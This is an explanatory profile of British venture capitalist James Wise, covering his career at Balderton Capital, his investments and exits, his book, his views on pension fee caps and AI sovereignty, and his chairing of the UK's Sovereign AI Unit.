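# James Wise: from Balderton Capital to the UK's Sovereign AI Unit

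## Education, first jobs and entry into venture capital

James Wise (born 1986) is a British venture capitalist from Manchester. He is a partner at Balderton Capital, a London firm that buys stakes in young European technology companies, and the first chair of the Sovereign AI Unit, a government body with up to £500 million to invest in British AI companies. The unit's website, Sovereign AI, lists him as chair. *James Wise*, a 2026 London Tech Week speaker profile, lists both posts and names AI first among the fields in which he invests for Balderton.

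Wise's career is of public interest because he picks AI companies for private investors for a living and also chairs the body through which the British state picks them. Where he learned to judge companies, and what kind of success venture capital rewards, therefore bear on how the government spends public money.

Most of the published detail about his early years comes from short profiles. GIANT Health's *James Wise*, a 2020 conference speaker page, and The Org's *James Wise*, a staff directory entry, both open with the same sentence as Balderton Capital's *James Wise*, the firm's own page about him. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because on many points the only real source is his employer.

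### Oxford and McKinsey

Wise studied politics, philosophy and economics at Oxford. GIANT Health lists his degree as an MA, which does not imply a second course, because Oxford lets its BA graduates take the title some years later without further exams. He has since lectured at Oxford on responsible capitalism and the social impact of technology, according to The Org. The profiles do not date the degree, but a three-year course begun at the usual age would have ended in 2007 or 2008.

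The first job listed in his profiles is at McKinsey & Company, the management consultancy. He gave the fullest account of it in a March 2015 podcast interview, which survives in writing as a set of machine-made notes, Deciphr AI's *20 VC 019 Funding the Future with James Wise of Balderton Capital*. According to the notes, he built websites as a teenager, consulted for McKinsey in West Africa, the Middle East and London, moved on to work with technology companies, and then helped launch a fund for social enterprises. The notes are not entirely reliable, since the software transcribed "Balderton Capital" as "Bulldog and Capital". The podcast's own page, The Twenty Minute VC's *Funding the Future with James Wise of Balderton Capital* (2015), confirms the consulting and mentions work with entrepreneurs in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, though not West Africa specifically.

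It is less clear whether that work with entrepreneurs was part of his job at McKinsey. The Twenty Minute VC presented it that way, but Balderton Capital lists the two separately and does not mention the Middle East. SXSW London's *James Wise*, another speaker profile, also mentions a period at an unnamed fintech (financial technology) start-up. If the order in the podcast notes is right, he probably worked there between McKinsey and the social fund, and all of this must fit into a few years.

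### How a venture fund makes money

According to Balderton Capital, Wise next helped "to launch and run one of the UK's first social venture funds".

A venture capital firm pools investors' money in a fund and uses it to buy stakes in young companies. The investors, typically pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families, commit their money for a fixed number of years. The firm's partners, its senior members, choose the companies and share in the profits. Because a start-up's shares do not trade on an exchange, the fund usually gets its money back only at an "exit", when another company buys the start-up or it lists on a stock market. Most of the companies never reach an exit or exit for very little, but a few can repay the whole fund.

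Suppose investors commit £100 million. The firm charges them a management fee of 2% a year for ten years, £20 million in all, to pay for salaries and offices. It invests the remaining £80 million in 20 companies, £4 million each.

| Outcome (invented figures) | Companies | Money in | Money back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 12 | £48m | £0 |
| Money back, no gain | 6 | £24m | £24m |
| Good win, 14 times the stake | 1 | £4m | £56m |
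| Very large win, 55 times the stake | 1 | £4m | £220m |
| Whole fund | 20 | £80m | £300m |

A fund can make 55 times its money through ordinary steps. It pays £4 million for 20% of a company worth £20 million. Later investors put in more money and receive new shares, which shrinks the fund's holding to 11%. The company then sells for £2 billion, so the fund's share is £220 million.

Of the £300 million that comes back, the first £100 million repays the investors and the other £200 million is profit. The firm keeps a share of the profit, called carried interest and often set at 20%. Here that is £40 million, which leaves £160 million of the profit for the investors. They finish with £260 million for their original £100 million, and the firm earns £60 million, including fees.

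Without its largest win, the fund would get back £80 million. The investors would lose £20 million, and the firm would earn its fees but no carried interest. If the firm had missed the £56 million company instead, the investors would still have more than doubled their money. A partner therefore has good reason to care much more about finding the one enormous success than about avoiding failures.

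Balderton plans on the same pattern. *Venture Capital Investing* (2022), a Balderton slide deck, describes an illustrative fund that makes 20 to 25 first investments and aims to return four times the fund. The firm writes off about half of the investments, and six more only return the money. Of the rest, three exit at $500 million or more, three at $1 billion or more, and one at $10 billion or more. Balderton was then seeking 15–20% of a company for an average of $12 million at Series A, the first large round after the initial "seed" money. Even if later rounds cut that stake to 10%, it would be worth $1 billion in a $10 billion company, more than the whole $600 million early-stage fund that Balderton raised in 2021.

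The model fund in the slides lasts 12 years, and according to Deciphr AI's notes on the 2015 interview, Wise said a firm holds an investment for 7.1 years on average. A partner with a right to carried interest can therefore have a financial stake in a company long after choosing it, even if he has since taken other posts.

### The social venture fund and the post in Parliament

In a one-line biography on the same slides, Balderton Capital describes Wise as "Previously Director at Social Business Trust". It is fairly safe to infer that this is the "social venture fund" in his profiles. The trust started in 2010, which fits the rest of his dates, and it is a charity, according to Permira (2018), a private equity firm that supports it. When Wise returned to the podcast, The Twenty Minute VC's *Europe's Youngest Series A Venture Partner, James Wise @ Balderton Capital* (2016) introduced him as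 having come to venture capital after "setting up and running a charity".

"Setting up" may overstate Wise's role in Social Business Trust. *The story of Social Business Trust* (2015), in the social enterprise magazine Pioneers Post, names social entrepreneur Adele Blakebrough and Damon Buffini, then managing partner of Permira, as the two founders and does not mention Wise. Balderton's wording, that he "helped" to launch and run a fund, fits this account better.

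The trust supports social enterprises, organisations that exist for a social purpose and pay for most of their work by trading. It chose them much as an investment firm would. An applicant needed turnover of £1 million, mostly from trading, a strong management team and a wish to grow. The trust's staff examined the business with help from people on loan from the accountancy firm EY and from British Gas. A senior executive from one of the partner companies then reviewed it before an investment committee decided. Pioneers Post reported that the trust had considered more than 800 ventures and taken on 13 by October 2015.

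After the choice, the trust worked quite differently from a venture capital firm. It gave cash grants and the free time of professionals from its corporate partners, among them the consultancy Bain & Company and the law firm Clifford Chance. "The money that we have given them is a gift," Blakebrough told the magazine, and she said the same of the time. The trust had no stake to sell later, so there was no profit from which anyone could take carried interest. It measured its return by the number of people helped, and aimed to help a million disadvantaged people in the UK.

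The difference also changes which organisations are worth backing. A venture fund can afford to lose half its companies because one winner covers the losses. A charity that makes gifts gets no such return, so it makes sense that the trust wanted established businesses with £1 million in turnover, where a venture firm might back two founders and a prototype.

Between 2012 and early 2016, Social Business Trust gave the London Early Years Foundation, a nursery group that offers places regardless of what families can pay, £500,000 in grants and £1.4 million worth of business expertise, by the trust's own figures (Social Business Trust, 2016). Nearly three-quarters of the help, by value, was people's time. Much of this help came after Wise had left. In November 2012, around the end of his time there, the trust had backed six enterprises, and British Gas had just promised it £5 million in cash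 and in-kind support over five years, on top of £10 million from six other companies, according to Pioneers Post's *British Gas fuels Social Business Trust* (2012).

*Responsible capitalism and behavioural change*, an evaluation by the London think tank IPPR, treats the trust as a form of corporate social responsibility rather than an investment fund, and its recommendations are about how companies should involve their staff. In its interviews, people who had spent time inside the social enterprises thought more highly of the scheme than those less closely involved. "Venture" fairly describes how the trust selected and coached organisations, but not how it used money.

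In 2022, Balderton Capital credited Wise with 11 years of "venture and start-up experience", and in 2026 London Tech Week credited him with 15 years as a venture investor. Both counts start in about 2011, before he joined Balderton, and appear to include his time at a grant-making charity.

Balderton Capital states that in 2011 he also served as a specialist adviser to Parliament, an outside expert who helps a select committee with its inquiries. It does not name the committee. It may have been the Public Administration Select Committee, which that February opened an inquiry into the "Big Society", the prime minister's policy of empowering communities and opening up public services (UK Parliament, *PASC launches inquiry into Government 'Big Society' policy*, 2011). In December the committee reported that the policy lacked a clear plan and that smaller charities faced barriers in winning public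 contracts (UK Parliament, *Big Society doesn't do enough to help the 'little society'*, 2011). The year and subject match Wise's work at the time, but this evidence is circumstantial.

### Joining Balderton

Balderton began in 2000 as Benchmark Capital Europe, an offshoot of the American venture firm Benchmark, and became independent in 2007. Its partner Rana Yared noted in *A new chapter begins*, an Oliver Wyman podcast interview, that it is one of the older venture firms in Europe. When Wise arrived, its most recent early-stage fund was a $484 million fund raised in 2009.

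Sources disagree about when Wise joined Balderton Capital. The firm gives 2013, while The Network's *James Wise*, a third-party career listing, gives 2012. Two older sources favour 2012 or a date close to it. According to Deciphr AI's notes on the podcast interview posted on 11 March 2015, Wise had been at the firm for "over two years", so he must have started before mid-March 2013. When he was promoted in January 2016, the business news site FinSMEs reported that he and his colleague Rob Moffat had eleven years on the investment team between them. Moffat joined in 2009, so he had at most seven of those years, which leaves Wise with at least four and a start no later than January 2012, though someone may have rounded up the total. A start in late 2012 would fit reasonably well with everything except Balderton's own date, which would be off by only a few weeks or months.

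By March 2015 Wise was a principal, usually the rank below partner, according to The Twenty Minute VC. Balderton made him and Moffat partners on 5 January 2016, bringing the partnership to eight. *Welcome to the Partnership, Rob and James* (Balderton Capital, 2016) attributed the decision above all to praise from the companies the two men already worked with. One would expect a venture firm to write this, since it has to persuade founders to take its money. The announcement did not mention profits from their investments, but after three or four years few of Wise's could have reached an exit.

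The claim that Wise was Europe's youngest venture partner comes from his second podcast appearance, in April 2016, when The Twenty Minute VC called him, at 29, "the youngest partner at a Series A fund in Europe". People sometimes repeat the claim without "Series A", which makes it much broader, since many venture funds invest earlier or later. The show offered no comparison of partners' ages to support its claim, and Balderton had not mentioned his age when it promoted him.

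## Investments and board roles at Balderton Capital

When a venture firm "leads" a funding round, it negotiates the terms and usually puts in the most money. Within the firm, one person leads the deal, argues for it to colleagues and then usually joins the company's board. That person may be a director, who can vote on matters such as a sale, or a board observer, who attends without a vote. Wise's profiles don't clearly distinguish these roles. Balderton Capital calls him "a board member and observer" at companies including Depop, GoCardless, Sophia Genetics and Tibber, without specifying which seats carry a vote.

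Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, gives a more direct list of his own deals in *James Wise on why the Sovereign AI Unit criticism is wrong*, the notes to a May 2026 podcast. It credits him with leading the investments in Depop, GoCardless, Convergence and Prior Labs, but Balderton's own announcement at the time suggests that someone else led the GoCardless investment.

### Depop, GoCardless and Sophia Genetics

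Depop is an app for buying and selling second-hand clothes, which its mostly young users browse much like social media. Balderton first invested in 2015, when it led the Series A round, according to its *Depop raises $62M Series C to meet rising demand* (2019). But Unquote, a private-equity news service, lists Balderton in a €2 million seed round in 2012, then as joint leader, with the German investor Holtzbrinck, of an $8 million Series A in January 2015. If Unquote is right, Balderton first backed Depop at about the time Wise joined the firm, and his part was to argue for the bigger investment that followed, when he was still a principal. By a later round he was a partner, and he spoke for Balderton about Depop in a report by Henry Williams for Startups.co.uk.

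The American marketplace Etsy completed its $1.625 billion cash purchase of Depop on 12 July 2021. Depop had raised only about $100 million from investors, according to Sacra's *Etsy Acquires Depop for $1.625B*. Etsy has since sold it at a loss. eBay agreed to pay about $1.2 billion in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *EBay Buys Fashion Marketplace Depop, Reports Robust Results* (2026), and the sale closed on 30 July. Etsy received about $1.4 billion, including $200 million in adjustments and interest, according to FashionUnited's *Ebay completes 1.4 billion dollar Depop acquisition*. Balderton lost nothing from the lower price because Etsy had paid cash in 2021. Depop is the best-documented success among the deals credited to Wise, helped by a sale at a time when buyers were paying very high prices for technology companies.

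GoCardless collects payments from customers' bank accounts by Direct Debit. A gym, for example, asks each member for permission once, and GoCardless then collects the monthly payment without relying on a card that could expire or paying a card network fee. Banks had long offered Direct Debit to large companies, but most small ones could not get it.

Balderton led the company's $7 million Series B round in January 2014. Tim Bunting, a general partner, explained the investment in Balderton's announcement and joined the board. Wise became a partner two years later. He may well have found the company or done the analysis, and he evidently took on a board role later. Still, "led" is a generous word for his part in the deal, given Bunting's role.

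GoCardless grew fast and then lost value. It was processing a little over $200 million of payments a year when Balderton invested. Euromoney's *GoCardless and Nuapay say open banking will transform payments* reports that a funding round at the end of 2020 valued it at $970 million. Another in early 2022 valued it at $2.1 billion. It later cut a fifth of its staff to reduce its losses, according to PYMNTS's *Mollie Bolsters Payments Offerings With GoCardless Acquisition*. In December 2025 the Dutch payments company Mollie agreed to buy it for €1.1 billion ($1.28 billion), according to Linklaters (2025), the law firm that advised GoCardless. GoCardless (2026) announced that the purchase closed on 1 September 2026.

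That price is about 40% below the 2022 valuation. Balderton very probably still made a large profit because it invested so early, though neither its stake nor its proceeds are public. Those who invested in 2022 did worse, unless their terms gave them first claim on the sale money. Such terms are common and protect late investors at the expense of early ones such as Balderton.

Wise led Balderton's investment in Sophia Genetics, a Swiss company that raised $30 million in September 2017 (Balderton, 2017). Hospitals use sequencers to read patients' DNA, but someone must then work out which of the many genetic differences between people might explain an illness. Hospitals were either hiring their own specialists for this or relying on free software with little support. Sophia sold them online software that worked with any make of sequencer. It had customers in more than 330 hospitals and was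 helping to diagnose over 8,000 patients a month.

Wise's argument for Sophia was that, as sequencers became cheaper and more powerful, one company would profit by supplying "the defining software layer" on top of them, as Microsoft had done for PCs with Windows. Sophia has not come close to that so far. It listed on Nasdaq in July 2021 at $18 a share, and on 10 September 2026 its chairman sold some of his shares at $7.66, according to *Insider Selling* (Wilder, 2026). The price had recovered a little by the end of that month, judging by a fund holding described in *Sowell Financial Services LLC Buys 341,889 Shares of SOPHiA GENETICS SA $SOPH* (Hupp, 2026). The fund's shares were worth about $2.87 million and made up 0.41% of the company, which works out at $8.38 a share and a total value of roughly $700 million.

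Anyone who bought at the listing and held on has therefore lost more than half their money. SOPHiA GENETICS (2026) reported that revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 27% higher than a year before, but that the company was still making a loss. It had sold another $50 million of new shares in June, according to an earlier company release. Balderton invested four years before the listing at a price it did not announce, so it could be in profit at $8 a share. It could also have sold some of its holding long ago.

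### Convergence and Prior Labs

Descriptions of Wise's investments have changed with the market. In 2020 GIANT Health listed "security, enterprise and healthtech", and by 2026 SXSW London listed AI, energy and health. Some of this change is relabelling, since Balderton was already promoting Sophia as an AI company in 2017. But Convergence and Prior Labs were a different kind of investment. Each was at most a few months old when Balderton backed it, and much of what it offered was a small group of researchers.

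Machine-learning engineers Marvin Purtorab and Andy Toulis founded Convergence in London in April 2024. Its product was a web agent, a program that follows instructions in ordinary language by opening web pages, clicking and typing. A user could ask it to book a holiday, order groceries or sort email. These tasks are hard to automate because websites are untidy and keep changing. According to Salesforce, the American business-software company that bought Convergence, the agents could adjust to pop-ups, errors and redesigned pages as they worked.

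Balderton led a $12 million round that Convergence announced in September 2024, and Salesforce's investment arm took part, according to Goodwin's *Convergence to be acquired by Salesforce* (2025). Wise was on Convergence's board, and in Balderton's *Convergence, a pioneer in AI agent technology, signs a definitive agreement* he described himself as the company's "first user". Salesforce announced the purchase in May 2025 and completed it on 11 June, without disclosing the price. Salesforce said it was buying people even more than technology, according to TechTarget's *Salesforce acquisition of Convergence adds Agentforce talent*.

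Wise published one figure, a 300% internal rate of return for Balderton on Convergence, in a LinkedIn post that he later edited, according to Sifted's *Balderton-backed AI agent startup Convergence acquired by Salesforce a year after launch* (2025). An internal rate of return is the yearly rate at which the money invested would have to grow to equal the payout, so at 300% money quadruples in a year. If Balderton paid in September 2024 and Salesforce paid out nine months later, in June 2025, the investment returned about 2.8 times its cost. If Balderton paid as early as April 2024, when the company began, the multiple would be about five.

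A quick sale can produce a very high annual rate of return and still add little to a venture fund as a whole. Even if Balderton had supplied the entire $12 million and received five times as much, the $60 million would equal only a tenth of the firm's 2021 early-stage fund.

Prior Labs, based in Freiburg, Germany, makes AI models for data in tables. Suppose a hospital has a table of 500 past patients, with a column for each test result and a last column showing who had cancer, and wants to predict that last entry for a new patient. The usual method is to train a new model on those 500 rows, often one that combines hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. A specialist may then spend hours tuning the model, which can't be used for any other table.

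The company's developers trained its model, TabPFN, on 130 million artificial tables, which taught it general ways to infer missing entries from the rest of a table. The hospital gives it the 500 complete rows and the new patient's incomplete one, and it fills the gap at once, without further training. In a paper in *Nature*, TabPFN beat the best existing methods on more than 96% of the small tables tested and took 2.8 seconds to outdo what they achieved in four hours, according to Balderton's *Prior Labs raises €9m to revolutionise how businesses interact*. But many companies' tables run to millions of rows, and Prior Labs has since been extending the models to tables of that size.

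Wise met the founders, Frank Hutter, Noah Hollmann and Sauraj Gambhir, before the company existed, a meeting that the Sifted podcast includes in its account of how the sale came about. In *SAP announces intent to acquire Prior Labs*, Wise explained that a shared interest in this kind of model had brought them together, and that he and his colleagues asked people working in the field around the world before deciding to back this team. The *Nature* paper came out within a month of the investment. The investment is the strongest evidence in his record of an early and well-informed choice. He had picked a technical field that most AI investors were ignoring in favour of chatbots, and the company never needed another funding round.

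The German software company SAP announced in May 2026 that it would buy Prior Labs, and completed the deal by mid-July. Tech.eu (2026) gave the price as over €1 billion, but this appears to be a mistake. SAP did not disclose the price, and both the company and Futurum's *SAP Completes Prior Labs Acquisition to Advance Structured Data AI* described €1 billion as the minimum SAP would invest in the laboratory over the next four years. According to Index.vn, unnamed sources told the newsletter Pathfounders that SAP was paying well over half a billion dollars up front, almost all in cash, which is the best available estimate of the price.

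If that is right, Prior Labs was a far bigger success than Convergence. A hypothetical but plausible 15% stake would bring in $75 million on a $500 million sale, and it would have cost less than €9 million because several other investors shared the round. One of them was the foundation of Hans-Werner Hector, a co-founder of SAP. In both of Wise's AI sales, the buyer therefore had some earlier connection to the company, although a founder's private foundation is a much looser link than Salesforce's own investment arm.

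His current companies include Writer, which sells AI systems to large businesses; Tibber, a Norwegian electricity supplier; and Quantum Systems, a German maker of drones for armed forces, emergency services and industry. London Tech Week lists all three but doesn't give his role in them. According to Balderton, Quantum Systems raised €160 million in 2025 and then another €180 million at three times the valuation.

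### Selling to foreign buyers

Foreign buyers acquired the three British companies among these five, Depop, GoCardless and Convergence. However, a German company bought Prior Labs, which remains in Germany.

Wise has defended such sales but criticised the conditions that lead to them. When Salesforce bought Convergence, he wrote that the team would remain "an integral part of the UK's AI ecosystem" and would keep growing there. He was a director of Convergence, so he was unlikely to criticise the sale publicly. On the Anglofuturism podcast in 2026, he rejected the idea that Britain simply lost DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. He said its staff stayed and paid taxes in Britain, and Google's parent company spent billions on it there. But he also argued that Britain "feeds promising companies to the US", chiefly because its pension funds no longer supply the capital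 to keep them.

The two positions are consistent if the problem is a shortage of British money rather than foreign ownership itself. The sale of Prior Labs to SAP gives some support for this, though the company is not British. Hutter said the reason for the sale was the resources it would bring, and Tech.eu reported that the company could not have afforded multi-year research programmes on its own. Convergence fits less well. It sold eight months after announcing a $12 million round, long before it would have needed more money than British investors can provide, unless its founders already expected to need that much soon.

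### How good is the record?

Wise has not been shown to have led Balderton's best-known investments, Revolut and Wayve. The firm led the first funding round of Revolut, the London banking app, with £1.5 million in 2015, and Revolut reached a valuation of $75 billion in 2025. It also backed Wayve, a British developer of self-driving technology, whose latest round valued it at $8.6 billion. Balderton presents both as investments by the firm, and neither the notes to the Anglofuturism podcast episode nor Wise's profiles credit him with leading them. Readers could still get that impression, because he naturally says "we" when he writes about the firm's successes, and the episode notes call a Balderton fund that held Revolut "his early fund". A partner with carried interest in such a fund would profit from Revolut whoever chose it, so that profit would tell us little about his judgement.

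The profiles also leave out disappointments. In 2020 GIANT Health listed him as a board member of Detectify, a Swedish web-security company, and Kaia Health, which makes an app for treating back pain. Seedtable, another podcast on European start-ups, credited him with leading both investments. Later profiles omit them. Sword Health, a competitor, has since bought Kaia for up to $285 million in cash and shares, a respectable price but a small one compared with Depop's. The Org lists him as a director of Forecast, which makes project-management software. Balderton invested in Forecast in 2021, and Accelo, another software company, later bought it. Balderton gives the price in its summary of the Kaia sale but not in its summary of the Forecast sale, which suggests a poor result but does not prove one.

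His profiles and these other sources connect Wise with eleven companies by name, and there is no public sign that any of them has been written off or gone bankrupt. If each had the failure rate Balderton plans for, about half, the chance that all eleven would survive would be about one in 2,000. Some of them, particularly Sophia and Quantum Systems, were safer than that when Balderton invested, but the most likely explanation is still that the list leaves out failures. Balderton's portfolio has included failures such as VanMoof, a Dutch electric-bicycle maker that raised $128 million in 2021 and went bankrupt two years later, though no profile connects Wise with it.

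London Tech Week credits him with involvement in "over a dozen" sales and stock-market listings. That figure doesn't show whether he is better than other investors, because it leaves out how many investments he has made and what Balderton paid and received for each. It also takes little to count as involved, as the GoCardless announcement shows.

Balderton's model fund, which has seven exits at $500 million or more, is a rough standard for judging Wise's investments. Depop and GoCardless both passed $1 billion, Prior Labs probably passed $500 million, and Sophia is worth more than $500 million on Nasdaq. These are strong results for one partner among several, even if a colleague deserves much of the credit for GoCardless. They do not include the model's one $10 billion company, which at Balderton was Revolut.

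## Advisory posts, his book and his views on AI policy

Wise joined the Industrial Development Advisory Board on 17 April 2023 for a three-year term, according to the board's *Membership*. He had been advising ministers in that role for two and a half years when the government asked him to invest public money himself. Companies can seek grants and loans under the Industrial Development Act 1982, for instance to re-equip a factory, and the board gives ministers an independent opinion on the larger requests. Its chair and 6 to 12 other members work unpaid, according to the board's *About us*.

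The board met eleven times in the year to March 2025, three of them at short notice, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Industrial Development Act 1982 Annual Report* (2025). That year ministers used the Act to put £159 million into Sheffield Forgemasters, a steel company that supplies government programmes, and about £57 million into ports for floating wind turbines. This is quite different from venture capital, because the state is mostly paying for jobs and secure supplies rather than buying shares that might multiply in value. There is no public account of what Wise recommended on any case.

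### Charity posts

Wise joined the board of Doteveryone, a charity that campaigned for responsible technology, on 1 October 2019, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for DOTEVERYONE (06960661)*. In Doteveryone's announcement (2019), he wrote that new technology companies could do much good but lacked the tools and skills to grow in a way that was accountable to users, staff and society. He praised the charity for helping to build "the missing guide-rails for tech companies". The charity closed in 2020. The announcement also names Social Business Trust as his earlier employer, which confirms that the trust was the "social venture fund" in his other profiles.

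It is harder to tell when he was a trustee of Demos, a London think tank. A 2025 profile for an Institute of Physics event calls him a trustee, but he is not among the seven trustees listed in the Charity Commission's *Trustees Demos*, and Companies House lists the same seven as directors. Both lists are undated but include an appointment from November 2023. He may have joined after that, or he may have left earlier and not updated his biography.

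The link with Responsible AI UK, a publicly funded research programme, is weaker still. Its website carries Balderton's standard biography of Wise but lists no role or dates for him. A more recent profile by HumanX, a technology conference, lists him as a member of the investment committee of Christ Church, an Oxford college.

### *Start-Up Century*

Bloomsbury published Wise's only book, *Start-Up Century*, on 23 November 2023. Wise (2023) expects technology to automate traditional firms as it once automated farms and factories, and more people to work for themselves as a result. He calls this "everyday-everyone entrepreneurship". According to Kellblog's *Startup Century* (2024), he means that people own a meaningful part of what they produce, earn in proportion to its success, direct their own work most of the time, and choose how to solve a problem and whom to work with.

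Wise argues, in part, that starting a business has become cheap, citing a lawyer who quit her job and built a profitable website for do-it-yourself wills for just under £1,000. He has also traced the idea to his childhood in Manchester, where, he said, "everyone I knew was self-employed in some way". He complained that Britain thinks of entrepreneurs as founders of billion-dollar technology companies and forgets builders and contractors, according to Conchie in *Why London shouldn’t chase Silicon Valley in the global tech race*, a July 2024 interview for the newspaper City A.M.

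The trend is less certain than the book's subtitle, *Why We're All Becoming Entrepreneurs*, implies. Self-employment in the UK had fallen from about 5 million people in early 2020 to well under 4.5 million by the time the book came out, although some of those people had only changed how they described their work.

The book ends with sixteen proposals, grouped under finding work, fair work and fulfilling work. They include lessons in digital skills, generous funding for unemployed people who start businesses, and loans to help small firms expand. The boldest would offer 18-year-olds money to start a company as an alternative to a student loan. Wise gave the sum as £40,000 in the City A.M. interview and £50,000 on the Anglofuturism podcast in 2026. The later version is a no-recourse loan, so the lender cannot pursue the founder if the company fails.

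According to the podcast hosts, Wise argues that the state already supplies high-risk capital, because half of all student loans are never fully repaid. Half is roughly right, but the share depends heavily on when a student started. In 2023 the Department for Education expected about a quarter of English full-time undergraduates who had started in 2022 to repay in full, and about 60% of those starting a year later, on stricter terms.

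A bigger problem with the comparison is that a graduate repays 9% of her income above a threshold whatever job she finds, while a founder with a no-recourse loan owes nothing once the company has failed. Suppose the state makes 20 loans of £50,000, £1 million in all, and 12 of the companies fail. The other eight would have to repay £125,000 each for the state to break even. A venture fund could make up such losses with one successful company because it owns shares, but a borrower repays only the loan and some interest. Wise described his idea as venture capital, but unless the state also took a stake, it would be a subsidy, though perhaps a worthwhile one.

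The government also lends to new founders through its Start Up Loans scheme, which operates under the same Act that Wise's board advised on. The scheme lent £134 million in 2024/25 and has lent more than £1.2 billion since it began. But these are personal loans of up to £25,000, and the borrower still owes the money if the business closes. Wise's proposal would remove the fear of being left with that debt, but it could be expensive. If 1% of the roughly 800,000 people who turn 18 each year took £50,000, the state would lend £400 million a year, three times as much as it does through Start Up Loans.

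Reviewers disagreed about the book. On Kellblog, Dave Kellogg praised its history and its willingness to discuss losers as well as winners, but he is an executive-in-residence at Balderton. A more independent review of *Start-Up Century* in Publishers Weekly called it "enthusiastic if unrealistic". The reviewer thought Wise was so candid about the insecurity of most entrepreneurs' finances that readers may doubt his remedy, and also asked who would work for all these entrepreneurs' companies. Wise's definition of an entrepreneur partly answers this because it includes freelancers, who need no staff, but it doesn't explain how a company that needs 200 employees would find them.

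### Pension funds and the fee cap

Wise blames government rules for the shortage of British pension money for start-ups. In 2024 he told City A.M. that "we've handicapped our own pension funds". In 2026, according to the Anglofuturism hosts, he blamed a well-meant cap on fees because it treated ten years of work on a company's board like a hedge fund buying a share at the press of a button.

The cap limits what the default funds of defined contribution (DC) workplace pensions may charge savers to 0.75% a year. In a DC scheme, a worker's pension depends on how much was saved and how well it was invested. Venture firms typically charge 2% a year plus 20% of the profits, so The Entrepreneurs Network's *Should workplace pensions fund entrepreneurs?* calls the cap a key barrier.

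But the cap applies to a pension fund's whole portfolio, as UK Private Capital (2023), the venture and private equity industry's trade body, explained. Investments with low charges can therefore offset those with high charges. In April 2023 the government also exempted performance fees, such as carried interest, from the cap. The table assumes that ordinary investments cost 0.3% a year and that venture funds charge 2%, gain 20% in the year and keep a fifth of that gain.

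| Share of pension fund in venture capital | Fixed fees | Fixed fees plus carried interest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 5% | 0.385% | 0.585% |
| 10% | 0.47% | 0.87% |
| 25% | 0.725% | 1.725% |

With 5% in venture capital, the ordinary investments contribute 0.285 points to the annual charge and the venture funds 0.1. A 20% gain on that 5% adds one point to the value of the whole pension fund, of which the venture firms keep 0.2. The total is below the 0.75% cap, so a scheme could have made this investment in an ordinary year even under the old rules. It would have exceeded the cap only if its venture funds had gained more than about 36%. Wise's complaint was partly justified before April 2023, since a scheme could not know in advance whether an excellent year would put it over the limit.

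Now that only the fixed fees count, a scheme could hold about a quarter of its money in venture capital before reaching the cap. In practice it would stop much sooner. UK Private Capital reported that DC schemes typically aim to keep total fees below 0.4%, which in this example leaves room for just under 6% in venture capital. *Unlocking Pension Investment in Venture*, by the law firm Travers Smith, likewise found that schemes compete on very low fees, often below the cap, and that venture funds tie up money for years. Employers choosing a pension provider can compare current fees but not future returns.

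Price competition is therefore a bigger obstacle than the cap. Wise could fairly reply that the cap helped make schemes compete on cost. But removing the cap would do little by itself, and the industry now asks for broader reform. In its later evidence to Parliament, UK Private Capital wanted pension reform to shift attention to returns, "not just cost".

His own example does not fit the cap well either. He told the podcast that pension funds for coal miners and supermarket workers had put 1% or 2% into an early Balderton fund, and that their members ended up thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of pounds better off. The cap has never applied to miners' pensions, which are defined benefit schemes that promise a set income. Such schemes moved out of shares mainly because they had closed to new members and wanted safer assets to pay the pensions they owed. The gain he described is possible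 but needs a very good fund. If 1.5% of a pension fund's money quadruples, the whole fund grows by 4.5%, or £4,500 for every £100,000.

More pension money would help British start-ups. The Entrepreneurs Network calculated that 3% of the £1 trillion soon to be in DC pensions would be £30 billion. But Wise illustrated the shortage with a single funding round in which the American AI company Anthropic raised $65 billion, well over that sum.

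Venture firms would manage much of this new money and earn fees on it, so Wise has a financial interest in the argument. He also has an interest in the tax on carried interest, which venture firms' partners pay. In 2024 he warned that raising it would put off the foreign investors on whom British venture capital depends, although he accepted that some people abused the existing rules. Those investors do not pay the tax themselves, so any effect on foreign capital would be indirect.

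### Three levels of AI sovereignty

Wise also applies an investor's reasoning to AI sovereignty, asking what Britain must own and what it can safely buy. The Anglofuturism hosts summarise his answer as three levels. The minimum is resilience, which means that nobody can turn off Britain's chips overnight. He argues that this requires three or four suppliers, not British-made chips. The next level is economic, with Britain and ordinary Britons sharing in the profits from AI. The highest level is full national control, with the whole system subject to British law and regulators.

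Wise rejects the idea of building everything at home. By his account, about 35 countries contribute to a single token, the small piece of text that a model such as GPT produces at each step. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United States and China are spending enormous sums to copy them. The necessary quartz comes from one mine in North Carolina. Even Arm, the Cambridge chip designer, can't make a chip alone. Brookings (2026), an American think tank, agrees that no country can separate itself entirely from AI's global supply chains.

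This is a convincing case against self-sufficiency, but it does not show that three or four suppliers are enough. Nvidia, AMD and Google all design AI chips in the United States, and one Taiwanese company makes most of them. A single American export order could stop all three from supplying Britain. Wise answers that Britain needs leverage, meaning something other countries would not want to lose. He joked that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, would not turn off the chips of a country where he was being treated for a cough. But the US government can overrule Huang, as it did when it restricted Nvidia's sales to China against the company's wishes.

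*UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports that George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, shares the fear of a cut-off but concludes instead that the UK needs its own AI. The government's science advisers are also worried about Wise's economic level, and warned in October 2026 that without urgent action Britain could become merely a "high-value AI customer", according to *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* (Daws, 2026).

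The government's definition is vaguer than Wise's. A parliamentary committee had asked Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, to define sovereign AI capability, assess its current state and explain how to measure it. In her letter of 18 December 2025, Kendall (2025) wrote that it meant "ensuring the UK has what it needs to become a global leader in AI". She said this required domestic infrastructure and help for British companies to compete with larger rivals.

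That comes closest to Wise's economic level, though it includes some of the infrastructure that resilience would need. Kendall also wanted British chips to work alongside those of established suppliers, which fits Wise's preference for a mixture. But her definition sets no minimum, such as how long hospitals or the armed forces should be able to keep working if a foreign supplier withdrew. Wise's resilience level at least suggests a test, since officials could pick a supplier and work out what would stop without it.

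### AI risk, jobs and health care

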